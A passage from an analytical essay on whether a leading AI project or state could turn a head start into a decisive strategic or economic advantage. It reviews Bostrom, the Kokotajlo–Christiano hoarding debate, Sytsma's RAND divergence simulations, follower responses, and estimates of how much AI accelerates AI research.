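4. A project that has superintelligence while its rivals have nothing like it could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If the takeoff to superintelligence takes six weeks, the leader will finish about seven weeks before its rival starts. If the takeoff takes two years, the leader will be only an eighth of the way through when its rival starts. Bostrom therefore expected a takeoff of days or weeks to leave one project in front, and a takeoff of many years to leave several in competition. A takeoff of months could have either result. In an analysis for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise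 expect a slow takeoff to give competitors time to catch up. They add that a company that developed AGI commercially would probably license copies of it.

The duration of the takeoff matters more than the usual length of a lead. A one-month takeoff would have fitted within 14 of the 16 completed leads over other firms since GPT-4, a three-month takeoff within five, and a six-month takeoff within only one. The history of technological leads is evidence for the first premise but provides almost no evidence about the second.

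The fourth premise also requires the leader to have enough time after takeoff to turn its ability into power. This can be slow, as the United States had only 13 atomic bombs two years into its nuclear monopoly. Bostrom would answer that a superintelligence could find faster methods, but past cases can neither confirm nor rule this out.

### Kokotajlo's case for hoarding

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage relied on a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

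Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guessed, for example, that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of around 1910. At Christiano's pace, 30 years of progress would take only 0.3 to 3 years, so Kokotajlo thought a leader would need a lead of only that length. One commenter pointed out that Germany's army and factories were also from 1939, whereas a single AI company with a 30-year lead would still be in a country without one.

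Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the common objection that one project could pull ahead of everyone only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones and each of nine rivals has 50. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival only 1,050, although the rivals together have far more secrets than the leader. If having more ideas speeds up a project's research, the leader's margin keeps growing.

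An AI lead could escape the historical pattern only if the leader can keep its secrets. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints. Kokotajlo argued that an entire economy leaks more than one laboratory, and that England had to keep its secrets for decades. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. He also thought that a wealthy backer could support a project for years without sales, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind. He estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

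Christiano objected that secrecy is expensive. Companies normally benefit from one another's private inventions through trade, and a project that refuses to sell has less money for chips and energy. In 2019 the most ambitious AI projects could do without sales because they made little of value. Christiano argued that once AI became extremely valuable, companies that sold it would grow much faster than companies that hoarded it. He also doubted that AI progress came mainly from insights that a small group could keep to itself, rather than from computing power, data and software.

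Kokotajlo answered that hoarding fails only in the long run, and that a project might need just a few years. But he came to accept that in a very fast-growing economy, a rich backer could within a year become poor relative to companies that had reinvested their revenue. A government could avoid this by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Another participant suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine.

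By the end, the two disagreed mostly about who could pull ahead. Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and then easily win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a private company could do the same. His objection is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss a race between the United States and China, though a state would still need a large lead to begin with.

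### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later realized that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He thought none of his critics had caught the mistake.

Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader starts progressing ten times as fast as before. In the next four months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 40. How far ahead it is by the end of those months depends on when the follower speeds up.

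| When the follower speeds up tenfold | Gap after four months, in months of former progress | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 40 months |
| Four months after the leader | 40 | 4 months |
| Nine-tenths of the increase at once, through public research, and the rest four months later | 8 | 24 days |
| At the same time as the leader | 4 | 12 days |

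If the follower speeds up four months after the leader, the gap in progress becomes ten times as large, but the follower is still four months behind. If most progress comes from research that everyone can use, the gap in progress doubles while the lead in time falls from four months to 24 days. Kokotajlo considered the second case more realistic. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

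Kokotajlo's original argument would still work for a leader that did a large share of the world's research. He guessed that 30% of the strategically relevant research might be enough, if one company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

It is unclear whether a lead measured in progress or in calendar time matters more for power. In a war that began today, 40 months of extra progress would matter more than the four months a rival would need to match it. By Kokotajlo's own standard of 30 years, or 360 months, a four-month lead would be decisive only if progress were 90 times faster than before. He suggested testing whether the number of years of lead needed to dominate others has fallen as innovation has sped up, but he had no data.

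If research accelerates while spying stays slow, the leader can keep more of its discoveries secret. But it will have trouble using those discoveries within four months if building factories, training soldiers and negotiating with allies also stay slow.

### Decisive economic advantage

Economic growth could widen a lead even if no single discovery did. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, asked when this would happen. A one-line model, far simpler than Sytsma's, shows the basic idea:

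dG/dt = (f − d)G

Suppose diffusion closes the gap between leader and follower at a continuous rate of 50% a year, while feedback widens it. If feedback widens the gap at 30% a year, the gap halves in 3.5 years. At 60% a year, it doubles in 6.9 years. The gap grows whenever the feedback rate is higher than the diffusion rate, regardless of the size of the original lead.

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an initial lead that feedback widens until the follower can no longer catch up in any useful amount of time. The definition concerns income, and Sytsma does not claim that a much richer country could force others to obey it.

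The full model has two groups of countries, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. It measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so that zero means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once the initial head start has faded, and with simpler letters than Sytsma's, the main equations are

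dT/dt = aT + pD

dD/dt = bD + qT

dH/dt = cH + mY

T is the gap in AI quality, D the gap in how widely each economy uses AI, H the gap in computing hardware and Y the gap in income per person. The numbers b and c are negative because a follower can adopt AI and build hardware too. The number a is negative if AI technology spreads to the follower, but positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. The other three numbers link the gaps. Using AI widely provides experience that improves it (p), better AI gets more use (q), and income pays for hardware (m).

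If a country wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, H replaces D in the first equation and limits deployment. The income gap also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If capital adjusts slowly, a sudden tenfold productivity advantage produces only a fivefold income gap at first, and the rest follows as investment catches up. Combining these possibilities gives four cases.

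| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | Technology and deployment determine whether the gap widens | The speed at which income pays for new hardware also matters |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The condition is the same, but the income gap takes longer to appear | Technology, hardware and capital all affect one another |

With enough hardware, the gap closes if

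a + b < 0 and ab > pq

For example, let a and b both be −0.2. If p and q are both 0.1, ab is 0.04 and pq is 0.01, so the gap closes. If p and q are both 0.3, pq rises to 0.09 and the gap (in logarithms) eventually grows by about 10% a year, even though a and b are still negative. In what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, the leader uses its AI more, learns more from using it, and so improves it faster than the follower can copy it.

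When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the gap closes if

a + c + m < 0 and a(c + m) > pm

A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead. If the leader's higher income lets it build hardware faster than the follower can, the follower will always have less computing power to use and learn from.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values from wide ranges.

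| Number | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a (technology's effect on itself) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses value, and forecasts of automated AI research |
| b (deployment's effect on itself) | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| c (hardware's effect on itself) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| m (income's effect on hardware) | 0.003 to 0.10 | From today's cloud spending to a wartime effort |
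| p and q (learning from use, and use of better AI) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |

The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Within 20 years, 2,024 of the simulations (51%) reached a hundredfold income gap. In another 28%, the two sides were diverging more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. In the other 21%, the two sides were converging.

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With fast capital, the share of outcomes that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a 24-month one. But the share that converged stayed near 20% regardless of the head start's length. If the model is right, the usual length of a lead affects how extreme the outcome is and when it happens, but hardly affects whether the lead grows.

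Of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology (a positive value of *a*), which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and two through the development flywheel alone. A summary with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest simulation took about three years.

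These results depend heavily on the range for a. Every value from −0.30 to 0.50 was equally likely, so about five in eight simulations, or roughly 2,500, had self-reinforcing technology from the start. Of these, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500. The 51% therefore mostly reflects how often the chosen range assumes an intelligence explosion, and is not an estimate of how likely one is.

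The top of that range comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 a year in logarithms and assumes that automated research would make it improve four times as fast. Half of the extra progress would matter for the quality of technology, and a quarter of that would stay with the leader:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

The result, rounded down to 0.5, is a fixed amount by which the gap would widen each year, but the model multiplies the gap by the parameter *a*. The two agree only when the gap is about 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. Beyond that point, the leader's speed advantage in the model grows with the gap, which the calculation does not justify.

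Other assumptions in the model also favour lasting divergence. Its parameters stay constant for 20 years, and catching up gets no easier as the gap grows, even though a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catch-up were stronger at larger gaps, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. The model also leaves out alliances and other countries' responses, and it assumes that nobody loses control of the AI.

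### When a follower could still respond

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its access to chips and other supplies. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

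| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Timing mattered most in an intelligence explosion. Strong denial worked in about 25% of those cases if it began early, but the success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts.

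That conclusion is less convincing for cases without an intelligence explosion. In those cases, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial from the same starting point, and beginning it somewhat earlier made little difference. There were also only about 80 such cases. The low success rates in an intelligence explosion follow partly from how the study defines denial. Even strong denial lowers a by only 0.06. If a were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, that reduction would make it negative only 12% of the time, so most of these explosions would continue whatever else the follower did. A follower may also be unable to carry out denial at all, since it would need some control over the leader's chips or supplies.

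### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most important parameter in Sytsma's model is therefore how strongly AI technology reinforces itself. Developers have begun to publish evidence on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is speeding up its work by handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It also says that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic has an interest in making its results look impressive, but the larger problem is that faster work doesn't by itself mean progress will keep accelerating.

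Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when it would. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019. Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. They directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which can help with the research. Acceleration can sustain itself, without more people or chips, if

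direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1%. The total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so the growth rate falls over time unless companies add people or chips. If each 1% gain in capability sped up research by 2%, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate. In traditional industries, where only the direct effect operates, the total is well below 1.

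Using Epoch's index of AI capability, Cunningham and colleagues then estimate roughly that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from developers' reports about their engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% since AI coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, 9% per point would multiply research productivity by 3.3 a year (1.09¹⁴), compared with 7.1 at the 15% threshold (1.15¹⁴).

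The estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use to run AI for research. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves across the whole development process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year.

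An acceleration could also run out. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Even eliminating that step would save only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI can also improve the other step. Research may also need more computing power for experiments, which better AI can't supply immediately. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

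AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. Algorithms are easier to test than plans for running a factory or fighting a war, where feedback is slower and less certain. A company could then have a large lead on measures of AI research but a much smaller one in anything that gave it power over other people.

A shift to self-amplifying AI progress might be hard to see as it began. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds. If an initial improvement is worth 10 units and the reproduction number is 0.8, the first three rounds add 10, 8 and 6.4 units, for a total of 24.4. With a reproduction number of 1.2, they add 10, 12 and 14.4, for a total of 36.4. Both look like rapid progress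 at first, but the first total can never exceed 50 units, while the second can grow without limit. The paper adds that AI can progress rapidly without any self-amplification, so speed alone is poor evidence of it.

### Do base rates still apply?

The best argument for using base rates is that self-improving AI would speed up the followers too. The length of past leads reflects how long rivals took to learn what the leader had done, and AI companies have learned from their rivals faster than most. A speedup that began at one company would probably reach its competitors a few months later, because they use similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and can study one another's products. The competitors would then remain about as many months behind as before.

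Sytsma's hundredfold income gap would require a far longer delay than any AI follower has had. In an economy growing 30% a year, which is already faster than any large economy has grown, a country that is a hundredth as rich as the leader is 17.5 years behind:

ln(100) / ln(1.3) = 17.5

A follower four months behind would be a hundredth as rich as the leader only if the leader's economy grew a hundredfold in four months. With slower growth, the follower would have to fall many years behind before the gap in wealth became that large, and it would have every incentive to prevent this by copying, stealing, forming alliances or threatening war. Even a much poorer state could still deter an attack if it had nuclear weapons.

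The best argument against relying on base rates is that they describe how long a lead lasts, and AI could change how much advantage a lead of that length gives. The capability gap between two projects with the same ability to improve themselves can grow very large while the delay between them stays the same. In a hypothetical example, the total effect in the formula of Cunningham and colleagues is 1.5, and the follower is always four months behind.

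| Years since the start | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 14 | 7 |
| 1.95 | 1,600 | 27 | 59 |

In this scenario, the leader's advantage looks ordinary for the first year. By 1.95 years, the leader is 59 times as efficient as its rival, which is still only four months behind. No earlier lead in this history grew that way, because no earlier product did most of the research on its own replacement. Such growth could not be predicted from the averages for nappies, battleships or even recent AI models.

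Leads might also grow longer, because a project would have a reason to keep its AI secret if the AI was more valuable for doing research than as a product. Christiano's point about the drawbacks of secrecy applies here, but a government could tolerate them for longer than a company.

The example in the table depends on a total effect above 1, which the current estimate does not support, and on that effect staying constant while efficiency rises 1,600-fold. In the formula, efficiency becomes infinite after two years, so in practice some limit would have to slow the growth before then, such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments take. The ratio stays below seven until the last ten weeks. A leader would have only those ten weeks to notice its advantage, decide to use it and act, and factory production speeds would still limit how soon it could get any manufactured goods it needed.
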